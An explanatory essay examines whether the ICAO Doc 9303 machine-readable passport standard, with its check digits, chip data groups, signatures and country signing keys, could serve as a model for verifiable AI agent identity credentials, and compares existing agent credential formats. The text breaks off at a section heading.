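# The ICAO passport standard (Doc 9303) as a template for AI agent identity credentials

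## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Doc 9303, *Machine Readable Travel Documents*, is the international specification for machine-readable passports, visas and official travel cards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes it in thirteen parts, now in their eighth edition. According to its introductory part, the work began in 1968, when ICAO set up a panel to find ways to speed travellers through passport control. The first edition followed in 1980, and Australia, Canada and the United States began issuing machine-readable passports based on it. These passports have a machine-readable zone of two printed lines, each 44 characters long, that an optical reader can scan. In 2006 ICAO added specifications for a chip, biometric data and the digital signatures that protect the chip's contents. A passport with such a chip is called an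 ePassport. More than 140 states and other bodies, including the United Nations, now issue ePassports, and according to ICAO's *ePassport Basics*, over a billion are in circulation.

The standard lets border officers everywhere judge documents from offices they have never dealt with. A common layout lets an officer in Nairobi read a Peruvian passport. Trusting the contents is harder, but with the right keys, the officer's system can use the chip's signature to confirm that Peru wrote the data and that nobody has altered them since. The receiving state must first obtain those keys. If 140 issuers swapped them in pairs, they would need 9,730 exchanges. ICAO considers a purely bilateral system too complex and error-prone, so it runs a shared directory. ICAO also concedes that an ePassport has hardly any advantage over an ordinary one where nobody checks the chip.

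AI agents raise a similar problem between companies. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as buying or booking, on behalf of a person or organisation. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) observes that every agent inside one company's systems is trusted by default. This doesn't work for requests from another organisation, because none of the common frameworks for building agents gives an agent an identity that an outsider can verify. The question is whether the passport arrangement could supply one. States issue, inspect and cancel passports, whereas private firms would do most of this work for agents.

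### A booking with five parties

Suppose a customer, C, asks a travel assistant for a return flight to Toronto for no more than $900. Firm B runs the assistant, an AI agent that uses a model from provider A. The agent finds a fare at airline D and asks D's booking system for a seat. It then passes the payment step to a sub-agent (a second agent that takes on part of the task) at provider E, which also contacts D. D has never done business with A, B or E.

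C is the principal here, the person on whose behalf the agent acts, and D is the verifier. An agent credential would be a signed statement about the agent that D, as an outsider, can check. The agent is its holder, the party that the credential describes. Who the issuer should be, the party that signs it, is an open question. Before selling the ticket, D would want to know:

- which company runs the agent, and whether D can hold that company to account if the booking goes wrong;
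- whether C really asked for this, and what C allowed: to search, to hold a seat or to buy, at what price and until when;
- which model and which instructions the agent is running, since its behaviour depends on both;
- whether the software at the other end is the agent that the credential describes, or a copy, or a thief with a stolen key;
- whether the sub-agent at E got its authority from B's agent, and no more authority than C gave;
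- whether all of this still holds at the moment of sale.

These questions are about different things, though people use "the agent's identity" for all of them. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority that a principal has delegated. In the booking, these are A's model, B's assistant with its own instructions and tools, one of perhaps thousands of processes that B is running at the time, and C's permission to spend 900 dollars. A credential can prove one of these without proving the others, so D could have proof that the agent uses A's model and still not know whether C wants the flight.

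Identification is easier with a passport, because it ties one document to one body and one issuing authority. If the chip can't be read, Doc 9303 still treats the passport as valid and recommends that the officer inspect the booklet and its holder more stringently. D has no booklet or traveller to inspect and can check only data.

### Signatures, certificates, trust anchors and revocation

A digital signature is a piece of data that lets anyone check who approved a message and whether it has changed since. It depends on a pair of keys: a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which the signer can hand to everybody. Doc 9303 defines a signature scheme as three algorithms, which in the usual notation are:

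- KeyGen(security parameter) → (sk, pk), which produces the private key sk and the public key pk;
- Sign(sk, m) → s, which turns a message m into a signature s;
- Verify(pk, m, s) → valid or invalid, where the answer is "valid" only if s came from signing m with the matching sk.

The check fails if even one character of the message changes, as ICAO explains in its introduction to passport cryptography. The signature does not hide the message, and the holder's details are also printed on the passport's data page. If B signs a claim that its assistant never exceeds a customer's budget, a valid signature proves that B's key signed the claim but not that the claim is true, so D must still decide whether to believe B.

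A public key is a long number, and D cannot tell from it whose key it is. A certificate is a file that links a public key to a named person, organisation or piece of software, and a body called a certificate authority signs it. D can check the certificate with the authority's public key, but then D needs a reason to accept that key too. Another certificate might provide that reason, and so on up a chain.

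The chain has to stop at a trust anchor, a public key that the verifier accepts directly and uses to decide whether to trust other keys. Doc 9303's glossary says trust in an anchor is "assumed and not derived". For an ePassport, the anchor is a national key of the issuing state. No calculation can show that an anchor deserves acceptance, so people have to establish this by other means. In a rating scheme that ICAO gives as an example, a national certificate gets the top grade if an official collected it by hand from known persons at an embassy. It gets the bottom grade if it came from a public website and there is nothing from a separate route to check it against. D would face the same sort of decision about A, B, or any auditor or registry that offered to vouch for them.

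Revocation is the withdrawal of a certificate or credential before it expires, for instance because someone has stolen the private key. It usually relies on a certificate revocation list, a signed list of certificates that verifiers should no longer trust. The signature on a revoked certificate still passes the mathematical check, so a verifier who doesn't consult the list won't detect the revocation. The passport system's lists cover certificates, including those for the keys that sign passports, but not individual travel documents. Under Doc 9303, when a state revokes a signing certificate, every document that depends on it is no longer trusted. D would often need more specific information, such as that B has shut down this one agent or that C changed plans a minute ago.

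### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication establishes who or what is at the other end, while authorisation decides what that party may do. Borders keep the two quite strictly separate. A Peruvian passport supports the traveller's claim to be a particular person, and a successful check of its chip shows that the data are genuine, come from Peru and have not changed. Permission to enter comes from the receiving state, which in Doc 9303's vocabulary issues the "authorization to travel", such as a visa. A border officer can therefore refuse entry to the rightful holder of an authentic passport.

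The two are easier to confuse for agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, reduces the service's question to whether this agent may take this action for this principal now. The foundation develops standards for logging in across websites. To answer the question, D must authenticate the software, and must separately authenticate C and have a record of what C meant to delegate. Delegation is the grant of limited authority from a principal to an agent, or from one agent to another. South reports that agents often skip it and act as the user. If B's assistant logged in to D with C's password, D could not tell, then or later, whether C or the software had made a purchase.

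### The argument for the passport template

With these terms, the case for modelling agent credentials on Doc 9303 comes down to seven premises.

1. **A common format lets any verifier read the credential.** D's system can find the issuer, the agent and the principal in it without first learning B's private conventions.
2. **Shared signing keys let a verifier authenticate the credential without a deal with every issuer.** D takes the keys from a common source, much as a border authority can.
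3. **Private firms can fill the roles that states fill for passports.** Somebody has to investigate B before signing anything about it, and answer for the mistakes.
4. **The issuer can tie the credential to its holder.** A passport has the traveller's face for this purpose; an agent is software, which anyone with access can copy.
5. **The credential contains what the verifier needs to know.** For D that includes C's permission and its limits, as well as names.
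6. **The issuer can withdraw the credential in time.** A cancellation that reaches D after the sale is of little use to C.
7. **Issuers will join and verifiers will check.** The best format has no effect on a booking system that ignores it.

If all seven hold, D can sell a seat to an agent from a firm it has never heard of, with good reason to believe that B takes responsibility for the agent and that C asked for the ticket.

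The passport system supports some of these premises much better than others. The format and the shared keys have worked across borders for years, and the mathematics does not require a signer to be a government. Doc 9303 already covers private verifiers, since its definition of an inspection system includes those of airlines and banks. A few issuers are not states, such as the United Nations, which issues a travel document called the laissez-passer. But the passport system has never had an issuer that is a commercial company vouching for its paying customers, or a holder that can exist in a thousand identical copies.

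The consequences also differ depending on which premise fails. If the credential is not securely tied to its holder, D may authenticate a genuine credential presented by a thief. If the credential omits C's permission, D can be certain that it is talking to B's assistant but has no basis for charging C. After some failures, D can still draw a narrower conclusion. A credential that only named B as the accountable firm would not need to describe the model or C's instructions, and D might accept it for a refundable fare. How much the template must provide depends on what D is risking.

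### Who has proposed it

Nobody seems to have published a proposal that names Doc 9303 as the model for agent credentials, so the argument above is a reconstruction. Parts of it have appeared separately. In *AgentDID* (2026), for example, trusted issuers sign statements about an agent so that third parties can verify the agent without a direct trust relationship, which is close to the premise about shared keys.

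The closest official text comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. In July, ITU (2026) announced a focus group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents. In the group's terms of reference, ITU suggests reviewing frameworks that already work across borders and gives ICAO's as the first example. This suggestion appears under human digital identity, although its wording also mentions "agent discovery". For AI agents themselves, ITU suggests in the same document that the group study how X.509, the certificate format that secure websites use, could evolve.

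*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on a national identity layer for agents in China, argues that an agent identity from that system would by default be no more valid in Europe than a Chinese national identity card is as a travel document. Using it across borders would require mutual recognition agreements or a mechanism independent of any jurisdiction, and neither exists for agents. Doc 9303 provides much of the equivalent for travellers. Biometric Update's *Indicio enables AI agents to verify digital travel credentials* describes one product that uses ICAO's specifications with AI agents, but its purpose is to let travellers prove their identity to an agent, not to identify the agent.

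Most "agent passports" seem to borrow only the word from real passports, and the term covers quite different things. DigiCert, a certificate company, sells an "AI Agent Passport" that links an agent to its policies, capabilities and human owner (*AI Agent Trust Overview*). GoDaddy's *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* argues for a naming system that finds agents through internet domain names. *VET Your Agent* (2025) defines a passport as a description of an agent's components together with the means of verifying each one's output. Its identifier is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the document itself. The definition doesn't include an issuer's signature, which is what gives a stranger reason to trust a passport.

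Sharif's (2026) "agent passport" is the closest in structure to the ICAO passport. It appears in *Agent Identity Framework*, an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The agent passport is a signed credential that names its issuing authority, and anyone with that authority's public key can verify it offline. Sharif leaves open whether the authority is a company's internal office, a commercial service or public infrastructure. *InterSAGE* (2026) specifies a single global registry that signs every agent's identity card, whereas in the passport system each state keeps its own anchor.

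Three rival proposals have other starting points. South's white paper would extend the web's existing identity standards, chiefly OAuth, the protocol that lets a user authorise one application to act in another. Sharif, in a separate draft, would copy web certificates by defining an X.509 certificate profile for AI agents. Otsuka and colleagues argue that agents differ too much from people for either approach, and want a design from first principles. None of the three is a finished alternative. As late as November 2026, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* reported finding no design that combined a checkable agent identity with trust across organisations, evidence of the model and its instructions, permission checks on each action and a tamper-evident record.

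## A common format for what the credential says

Airline D's booking system has to find the issuer, the agent and the dates in the data it receives before the airline can judge anything about B's assistant. States solved the same problem for passports with a fixed layout. They took decades to agree on it, and some passports still contain encoding errors.

### From printed lines to a chip

According to ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents*, the 1968 panel recommended optical character recognition, in which a machine reads printed characters, because the technology was mature, reliable and cost-effective. An officer without a machine can read the same characters by eye. ICAO's members made the format compulsory only in 2005, 25 years after the first edition. Every state had to start issuing machine-readable passports by 2010, and all non-machine-readable passports had to expire by 2015.

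Work on the chip began in 1998, when an ICAO working group started to compare biometric methods and ways of storing the data. The group had nearly finished by September 2001, when the attacks in the United States made secure documents a higher priority for governments. The current edition of Doc 9303, the eighth, dates from 2021, and experts have been drafting the ninth since February 2024. ICAO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Traveller Identification Programme (TAG/TRIP) Fifth Meeting Report* (2025) gives June 2027 as the planned date for final approval.

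In the machine-readable zone, a character's position determines its meaning. The first line gives the document type, the issuing state and the holder's name. The second line starts with nine places for the document number and one for a check digit, then continues with nationality, date of birth, sex and date of expiry. The symbol "<" fills unused places. Every state uses the same positions, so a reader doesn't need labels or knowledge of the issuer's language.

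The check digit lets the reader test whether it has read the number correctly. Microblink's *MRZ Check Digit*, a guide from a document-scanning company, gives the rule. Digits keep their own value, letters run from A = 10 to Z = 35, and "<" counts as 0. The reader multiplies the values by the weights 7, 3 and 1, over and over, adds up the products, and takes the remainder on division by 10. For the specimen number L898902C3:

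| Character | L | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | C | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 21 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Weight | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Product | 147 | 24 | 9 | 56 | 27 | 0 | 14 | 36 | 3 |

The products add up to 316, which leaves a remainder of 6, so the passport shows L898902C3 followed by 6. If a smudge makes the reader misread the final 3 as an 8, the sum becomes 321 and the remainder becomes 1, which reveals the error because it doesn't match the printed 6.

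More generally, misreading a character of value v as one of value v′ changes the sum by w(v′ − v), where w is the weight. None of the weights shares a factor with 10, so the remainder stays the same only when v′ − v is a multiple of 10. Two different digits always differ by less than 10, so the check catches any digit misread as another, but it can miss a letter misread as a digit. For example, L is worth 21 and 1 is worth 1, so misreading the opening L as a 1 would give a sum of 176, which also leaves a remainder of 6.

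As Didit's *MRZ Explained* puts it, "Check digits detect errors; they are not signatures." A forger who changes the final 3 to a 4 can easily work out the new sum, 317, and print a 7 as the check digit. Another check digit covers several fields together, but the forger can recalculate that one too, because the rule is public and involves no secret.

A line in the machine-readable zone can pass every check and still be ambiguous. Didit, which sells identity checks, gives shortened names and two-digit years as examples. An ICAO subgroup is looking at people with a single name, which is common in South and Southeast Asia, and at maiden names that appear elsewhere on the data page but not in the zone. *Updates to Doc 9303* (Rajeshkumar, 2025) explains that an automatic gate could not tell an ordinary passport from a diplomatic one by reading the zone, although the two may need different visas.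 ICAO has now assigned a second letter to each type, such as PP for a national passport and PD for a diplomatic one. All issuers must use the letters by 2028, which is 48 years after the first edition of Doc 9303.

### The chip's data groups

The chip stores its contents in numbered data groups. Every ePassport has data group 1 (DG1), which repeats the text of the machine-readable zone, and data group 2 (DG2), which contains the image of the holder's face. Others are optional under Doc 9303, including DG3 for fingerprints, which the European Union requires its members to fill. A state can therefore add data without every passport reader in the world having to support it.

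A separate file, the document security object, protects all the groups at once. It contains a hash, or fingerprint, of each group. The issuing state signs the list of hashes:

- the list is L = [H(DG1), H(DG2), …, H(DGn)], where H is the hash function;
- the signature is s = Sign(sk, L), where sk is the signer's private key.

A border system computes the hash of the photograph it has read, compares it with the hash in the list, and checks the signature with the state's public key. If a forger replaces the photograph, its hash no longer matches the one in the list, and if the forger also changes the listed hash, the signature check fails. Unlike the check digit, the signature detects deliberate changes, provided the border system has the right key.

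### When the format changed

ICAO is replacing how passports encode the face image in DG2. Its meeting report calls this the most significant change for states since the ePassport. Border systems had to be ready for the new encoding in early 2026, and issuers must adopt it by 2030. Biometric Update's *New ICAO biometric passport standard adds flexibility* reports that ICAO will not retire the old encoding until 2040. It also reports that just 22 percent of 62 people at a meeting of Frontex, the EU border agency, knew of the new standard and its effect on border systems.

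Experts tested specimens in Sydney in October 2024 and in Singapore in February 2025 to check whether passports and readers would work together. The first event had 13 participants with passports and 12 inspection systems, and the second had 10 of each. The testers prepared correct cards, cards with invented future extensions, and cards with deliberate errors.

| Result | Sydney | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
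| Correct encoding among specimens made from scratch | 25% | 82% |
| Correct encoding among all specimens | 52% | 86% |
| Readers' success with correct reference cards | 79% | 95% |
| Readers' success with simulated extensions | 54% | 95% |
| Readers' "success" with deliberately faulty cards | 37% | 62% |

According to ICAO's meeting report, 25 and 82 percent of all specimens were correct. Rajeshkumar, who leads the international working group behind the specifications, says these figures cover only the specimens that participants encoded from scratch. The overall figures are higher, but they are less informative about Sydney because 56 percent of the specimens there reused a ready-made data set.

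The results for faulty cards also need care, because they count a reader as successful if it displayed the face without any warning. Such cases make up most of the 62 percent in Singapore. Doc 9303 doesn't settle whether this behaviour is right, since it has no specification for inspection systems, but a separate test specification requires a reader to fail if there is an encoding error. An airport that followed the test strictly would reject genuine passports because of their issuers' clerical mistakes. ICAO has started work on functional requirements for inspection systems, which may become a new Part 15 of Doc 9303.

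These were specimens at events meant to expose faults, so the percentages do not estimate how many passports in circulation are defective. The improvement may also be partly due to who took part the second time. But travellers do carry passports with defects. A one-month analysis during a Finnish trial found 13 kinds, including lower-case country codes and data with the wrong stated length. Some can make the signature check fail even though nobody has tampered with the data.

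Everyone in Sydney could consult the same specification, yet three out of four attempts to encode the image from scratch went wrong. Besides a shared specification, interoperability required reference data, tests with faulty samples and a chance to correct mistakes. D and B would need the same, along with a rule for what D does when a credential is genuine but malformed. They could correct mistakes faster than states, because B can replace a credential overnight, while a traveller may carry the same passport for ten years.

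### What agent formats contain

There are several competing formats for describing an agent, including established standards designed for other purposes and proposals that only their authors have endorsed.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google, lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its skills and how to reach it. Otsuka and colleagues note that a signature can protect the card from alteration, but that A2A leaves decisions about identity and permission to other protocols. The publisher writes its own list of skills, so if B's card lists "flight booking", D knows that B made the claim but has no outside confirmation of it.

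The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has two web standards that work together. A decentralised identifier leads to a file with its owner's public keys, so the owner can prove control of the identifier. A verifiable credential is a set of claims, signed by an issuer, about the owner of such an identifier. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which agents from two organisations exchange verifiable credentials over A2A. The W3C standards specify how to package and sign a claim, but the issuer decides which claims to make about an agent.

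X.509 certificates are narrower. A website's certificate, for example, identifies the site by its domain name. An issuer could put facts about an agent into the format's extension fields, but *InterSAGE* calls this "semantically awkward". SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone) identifies workloads, which are individual running programs. It can do this with X.509 certificates, which are usually short-lived and are issued only after SPIFFE checks properties of the program. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and guidelines and rated only SPIFFE, which they grouped with a related standards effort, as ready for production. They add that SPIFFE confirms that a trusted process is running but does not guarantee what the process will do next.

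Several people have submitted individual drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) to fill the gap. Anyone may submit one, and it lapses after six months unless renewed. *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Fane, 2026) defines an identity record with a name, a type, a public key and a list of capabilities, and cites three other drafts called Agent Identity Protocol. Sharif's "agent passport" is another individual draft, with an expiry date of 6 October 2026.

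| Format | Status | What it describes | Operator | Model version | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | Published protocol | An agent as a service | Self-declared | No verified field | Self-declared skills |
| W3C verifiable credential | Adopted standard | Anything with an identifier | Up to the issuer | Up to the issuer | Up to the issuer |
| X.509 web certificate | Adopted standard | A domain name | At most a company name | None | None |
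| SPIFFE | Open specification in production use | A running program | Implied by the issuing domain | None | None |
| Fane's record | One author's draft | An agent with a key pair | A "controller" identifier | A general type, unverified | Namespace and action |
| Sharif's agent passport | One author's draft | One running instance | Issuer, but no separate operator | Not in the definition | Not in the definition |
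| *InterSAGE* identity card | Research proposal | An agent in one deployment | Separately signed | Code package | Signed upper limit |

The formats also describe different things. Suppose B starts a second copy of its assistant. For SPIFFE and Sharif, the copy is a new identity, but an agent card might not change. If D has put the first copy on its blocklist, this difference determines whether the second is blocked too.

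Credentials can also use similar words to mean different things. Fane and Sharif each define five trust levels, from 0 to 4. Sharif's levels measure how much assurance the issuer can give, from an unsigned identity at level 0 to a fully audited one at level 4. Fane's levels come from a score based on factors such as uptime, security alerts and completed actions, and level 0 means the agent is blocked. D's software could read a "3" correctly from either credential and still apply the wrong rule.

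Two agents could also end up with the same identifier. A state can make sure that it never gives two passports the same number, but Fane computes an agent's identifier from the first eight hexadecimal characters of a hash of its public key, which allows about 4.3 billion values. By the usual birthday calculation, the probability that at least two of 77,000 agents would share an identifier is about one half. Fane's procedure also compares the full public key with the registered one, so a careful verifier would notice, but the two agents would be indistinguishable in a log or block list that stored only the short identifier.

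Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues question whether agents need such a rigid format. They allow credentials to contain plain text, images or audio, reasoning that agents built on language models can interpret these. Organisations could then skip the long process of agreeing on fields. This might work for a loose judgement, such as whether a travel agent specialises in cycling holidays. But in a seat sale, D and B need to reach the same answer every time and may have to defend it later. Their prototype also showed limitations when the language model alone controlled the security procedure. Ordinary software should check the details that money depends on, and it needs fixed fields to do so.

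### A minimal credential for B's assistant

The simplest credential that D could use might look like this:

| Field | Value in the example | Do existing formats agree on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The body that signs | Largely: X.509 and verifiable credentials both have this field |
| Agent's public key | The key that the assistant uses | Largely |
| Valid from and until | 5 December, 09:00, to 6 December, 09:00 | Largely |
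| Revocation address | Where D can ask about cancellation | Several methods exist |
| Agent identifier | "B-travel-0417" | **No**: it may mean a service, a configuration or one process |
| Operator | Firm B and its company registration number | **No** |
| Model version | Provider A's model and its release date | **No** |
| Configuration | Hash of the assistant's instructions and tool list | **No** |
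| Capabilities | Search flights, hold seats, buy tickets | **No** |
| Signature | The issuer's signature over all the fields | Largely, though the algorithms vary |

The credential omits C's permission to spend 900 dollars because that permission changes with every booking. It belongs in a separate signed statement that refers to this credential.

There is agreement on the cryptographic fields but not on the fields that describe the agent, such as its operator. Several companies could count as the operator, since B writes the assistant's instructions, A supplies the model and a cloud company may run the servers. *InterSAGE* separates the developer, code package, operator and deployment context, and has each part signed independently. An attacker who takes over B's deployment then can't pass off different code as the original. But D must verify several signatures, and know whose they ought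 to be, before selling one ticket. For most sales D mainly needs a company to complain to, so demanding all four signatures wouldn't be worth the extra work.

The model version is harder still, because A could update its model without changing the name, which would make B's credential false, perhaps without B knowing. A hash of the model's internal parameters would identify the model exactly, but D has no copy of a proprietary model to compare it with. Developers often publish model cards, which describe a model's training data, intended use and test results. Otsuka and colleagues point out that these don't cryptographically guarantee that the model in use matches the description. The configuration field covers the assistant's instructions. D could tell from its hash that B had changed the instructions since last week, but not whether they were any good.

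Capabilities lack a shared vocabulary. Fane proposes pairs such as "payment:process" and reserves ten namespaces, including payments, files and databases. Companies may add their own names, but an outsider's software would not understand them without further work. The pair "payment:process" also cannot specify an amount or a currency, or distinguish holding a seat from buying it.

A first version could still follow the passport's data groups, requiring only the issuer, the operator, the agent's key, the dates, the revocation address and the signature, and putting everything else in optional groups. That might be enough for a refundable fare, but D couldn't react to a flaw in one model because it couldn't tell which agents used that model.

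### Showing the whole file or part of it

A longer list of fields gives D more to check but also more to store. ICAO has faced this problem with the Digital Travel Credential (DTC), a digital version of passport data that a traveller can send ahead of a journey. ICAO's *Digital Travel Credential (DTC) Policy Update* (2025) divides the DTC into a virtual component, which is a file, and a physical component, which links the file to something the traveller has. In the first of three types, the physical component is the passport itself. In the second, it is a device such as a phone, with the passport as a fallback. In the third, it is the device alone.

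The virtual component contains DG1, DG2 and the document security object, but no fingerprints. It has no protection against copying, so any recipient could keep the holder's facial image, name and passport number, together with a state's signature that proves them genuine. The policy requires secure transmission, but in November 2025 ICAO's advisory group was still asking for a common protocol.

An airline may want proof of a traveller's details without the facial image. ICAO lets a traveller send a subset of the data, such as DG1, as long as the link to the issuing authority stays intact. It calls the result a "micro-credential" and does not count it as a DTC, because border officers can't use it to establish identity without a biometric. ICAO also warns in a guide that altering a DTC or re-signing individual data elements breaks the chain of trust.

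The hashes in the security object make such a subset technically possible. A verifier with DG1 and the security object can check the text against its hash without seeing the photograph. But it can't check anything smaller than a data group. DG1 combines the name, passport number, nationality and date of birth, so a traveller who wants to prove only a nationality has to reveal the rest. This is sensible for border control, since the officer needs all of these details, but an airline, a hotel or a bar may not need them all.

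Verifiable credentials can work at the level of single fields, if the issuer chooses a signature method that allows it. One common method applies the passport's idea to each field:

- for field i, the issuer picks a random number rᵢ, known as a salt, and computes hᵢ = H(rᵢ, nameᵢ, valueᵢ);
- the issuer signs the list [h₁, h₂, …, hₙ] and gives the holder the list, the signature and all the salts;
- to reveal field i, the holder sends the list and signature with rᵢ, nameᵢ and valueᵢ, and the verifier recomputes hᵢ and looks for it in the list.

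Without the salt, D could guess the hidden field. If there were only 20 plausible model names, D could hash all 20 and see which one matched. With this method, B's assistant could show D its operator and expiry date while keeping its model private, which B may prefer for commercial reasons. The prototype by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues uses a simpler signature over a whole credential, so its agents can choose which credentials to present but cannot leave out a field.

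### Tracking

Even when fields are hidden, two verifiers can tell that they have dealt with the same agent. In the salted method, the list of hashes, the signature and the agent's public key are the same each time. If C's assistant shows them to D and then to a hotel in Toronto, the two companies can match their records even if neither has learned C's name. To prevent this, the issuer can supply a batch of single-use credentials, each with a fresh key and salts. More advanced signature schemes let the holder derive a new proof for every verifier, but they require more complicated software.

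How much this matters to C depends on what the identifier describes. If thousands of customers share one assistant, its identifier reveals little about C beyond the fact that C uses B. If B gives every customer a personal agent with a permanent identifier, different shops can use it to recognise C, much as they could use a passport number. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues favour long-lived identifiers on a ledger that agents in other organisations can read. The ledger entries contain no names or other attributes, but a stable identifier is enough to join records, and one purchase with a delivery address can link all of those records to C's name.

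Issuers can track agents as well. When an officer in Nairobi checks a Peruvian passport using keys already on file, Peru is not notified. In Fane's basic procedure, the verifier first asks the agent's identity provider for a random challenge, which the agent then signs. The provider can therefore record which businesses C's agent visits. Fane also defines a portable credential that a verifier can check offline, which prevents this tracking when the credential is used. But Fane's design records credential issuance in a public log, and if the entries are detailed enough, outsiders might learn how many agents B has and when B created them.

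D has legitimate reasons to want a stable identifier, which would let it recognise an assistant that had held 500 seats and bought none. A reasonable compromise is to keep the operator's name constant but give the agent a different identifier for each verifier, while B keeps a private record of which agent used which identifier. D can then complain to B or refuse all of B's agents. This protects customers of small firms less, because if B has only eleven customers, its name alone narrows the search to eleven people.

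## How states exchange and trust each other's signing keys

Even if B and D agreed on every field of a credential, D would still have to work out whose key had signed it. Border authorities face this question with every foreign ePassport. They answer it with passive authentication, which follows a chain of signatures from the data on the chip up to a national key. Software can do this automatically, but obtaining the right national key is slower and, after two decades, still involves embassies and visits to Montreal.

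### Passive authentication, step by step

ICAO explains that each issuing state has at least two kinds of key pair. One belongs to the country signing authority, the national certificate authority for passports, and other states use its public key as a trust anchor. The authority issues document signer certificates to the bodies that sign passports, such as the state printer, but doesn't sign passports itself. Each document signer has its own key pair.

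When a traveller hands a Peruvian passport to an officer in Nairobi, the inspection system goes through five steps:

1. It reads the data groups and the document security object (the list of hashes L and its signature s) from the chip.
2. It computes the hash H(DGᵢ) of each data group it has read and compares the result with the entry in L.
3. It computes Verify(pk_DS, L, s), where pk_DS is the public key in the document signer certificate.
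4. It computes Verify(pk_CS, d, t), where d is the content of the document signer certificate, t is the signature on it, and pk_CS is the public key of Peru's country signing authority.
5. It checks that Peru's current revocation list does not include the document signer certificate.

The chip can supply most of the inputs needed to check a passport's signature. GAO's *Border Security* (2010), a report by the US Congress's audit office, lists the hash values, the signature and the document signer certificate among the contents of US passport chips. But the revocation list and the country signing public key (pk_CS) have to come from elsewhere.

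Steps 2 and 3 stop a forger who only alters the data or the hashes. Another forger could make a new key pair, use it to sign an edited list of hashes, and add to the chip a document signer certificate in Peru's name. Both checks would then succeed, and only step 4 would reveal the fraud, because Peru's authority never signed that certificate.

As a last resort, the forger can invent the national key as well. A country signing certificate is self-signed, meaning that the authority uses its own private key to sign the certificate for its own public key, so anyone with ordinary software can make one with Peru's name on it. If Kenya accepted national certificates from the chip, or from any stranger who emailed one, a complete forgery would pass. Kenya therefore has to get pk_CS by a route that the forger doesn't control.

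Having two levels of keys limits the damage from a theft. Doc 9303 sets no fixed period for replacing document signer keys, but according to Netrust, the company that now runs ICAO's shared directory, states usually replace them after three months or 100,000 travel documents, whichever comes first. A state that issues two million passports a year would need at least 20 document signer keys a year. With ten-year passports, border checks would rely on about 200 of these keys' certificates at any one time. Kenya can check all of the certificates with a few national keys, and if a thief steals one document signer key, Peru can revoke it without casting doubt on the rest. Peru signs with its national key much less often, so it can keep that key under tighter control.

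### What a pass proves

If the private keys are still secret, a pass proves that a document signer authorised by Peru signed the data and that nobody has changed them since. Hornek (2026), in *ICAO Doc 9303 & Post Quantum Cryptography (PQC)*, treats the theft of private keys as a continuing problem, separate from the strength of the cryptography. Forgeries made with a stolen document signer key would pass all five steps until Peru noticed the theft and revoked the certificate.

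A copied chip also passes the signature check, because it contains the same data and the same signature. States can add anti-cloning checks, but ICAO leaves these optional. The signature check doesn't show that the passport belongs to the person holding it, so an officer or an automatic gate still has to compare faces. It also doesn't show whether the passport has been reported stolen. Interpol keeps a database of lost and stolen travel documents, but ICAO (2016) told its member states that the key directory cannot link to it because the directory does not handle document numbers. A passport issued under a false name also passes if, for example, a clerk accepted a false birth certificate.

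A failure can be just as hard to interpret. ICAO wants inspection systems to be able to show at least three results: success, no working chip, and failure. In the simplest version, "failure" covers everything that can go wrong after the system has reached the chip, and ICAO warns that this could send a lot of travellers to a second inspection. Many states therefore separate failures into different kinds. If Kenya has no Peruvian key, it can't complete step 4, which is different from completing it and finding a bad signature. D's software would need to make the same distinction. D might still let an agent whose issuer it doesn't recognise search for fares, but it should refuse an agent whose credential has a bad signature.

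### One authority per state and no global root

Web browsers accept a website's certificate if it can be traced to a root, a top-level key that the browser already trusts. Hornek describes the passport system as a sovereign framework with "no single root", in which each state manages its own keys. ICAO does not certify Peru's right to sign Peruvian passports, for example, and Peru can replace its key without ICAO's approval.

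This has political advantages, since no organisation can make a country's passports unverifiable by withdrawing one certificate. It also limits the damage from a stolen key. A thief with Peru's national key can forge only Peruvian passports, whereas a thief with a global root key could create a false authority for any country. The single registry that *InterSAGE* proposes for agents would be simpler for D, which would need only one anchor, but the theft of that registry's key would affect every agent at once. However, nobody in the passport system can remove a careless issuer for everybody. If Peru guarded its key badly, each receiving state would have to notice and respond.

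Within a state, however, ICAO insists on a single authority. Some states set up several, perhaps because different agencies issued different documents. ICAO's *Guidance Document Migrating Country Signing Certification Authority (CSCA)* (2018) gives practical reasons for having only one and explains how to merge several into one.

Other states need a single contact in the issuing state. When border officers see an unfamiliar certificate, they have to ask somebody whether it is genuine, and if the issuing state has several authorities, it may be unclear which one is responsible. Receiving states also can't tell whether they have all of the issuing state's keys. For example, if Kenya believed that Peru had only two certificates, it would not know to ask for a third, and it might well suspect a forgery when a passport signed under the third one arrived.

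Revocation causes a more technical problem. The passport system's revocation lists identify a certificate by its country code and serial number. If two Peruvian authorities each issue a certificate with the serial number 4711 and one of them revokes its own, a border system that finds "PE, 4711" on the list can't tell which certificate was revoked. It might then reject thousands of good passports. This can't happen if each state has one authority and one list, and the authority never reuses a serial number.

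Merging authorities later is a lot of work. ICAO tells the state to reissue all its subordinate certificates with new keys, copy every old revocation entry into the new list, and keep the old contact addresses working. Messages sent to an old address must reach the new authority within five working days while the old certificates remain valid, which can be up to 15 years.

A company could easily get into the same position. If provider A let its cloud division, its consumer division and a recent acquisition each set up a signing authority, D could not tell whether a fourth certificate in A's name came from a new A office or from a criminal. D could phone one provider to check, but could hardly do so for several hundred.

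### Replacing a national key

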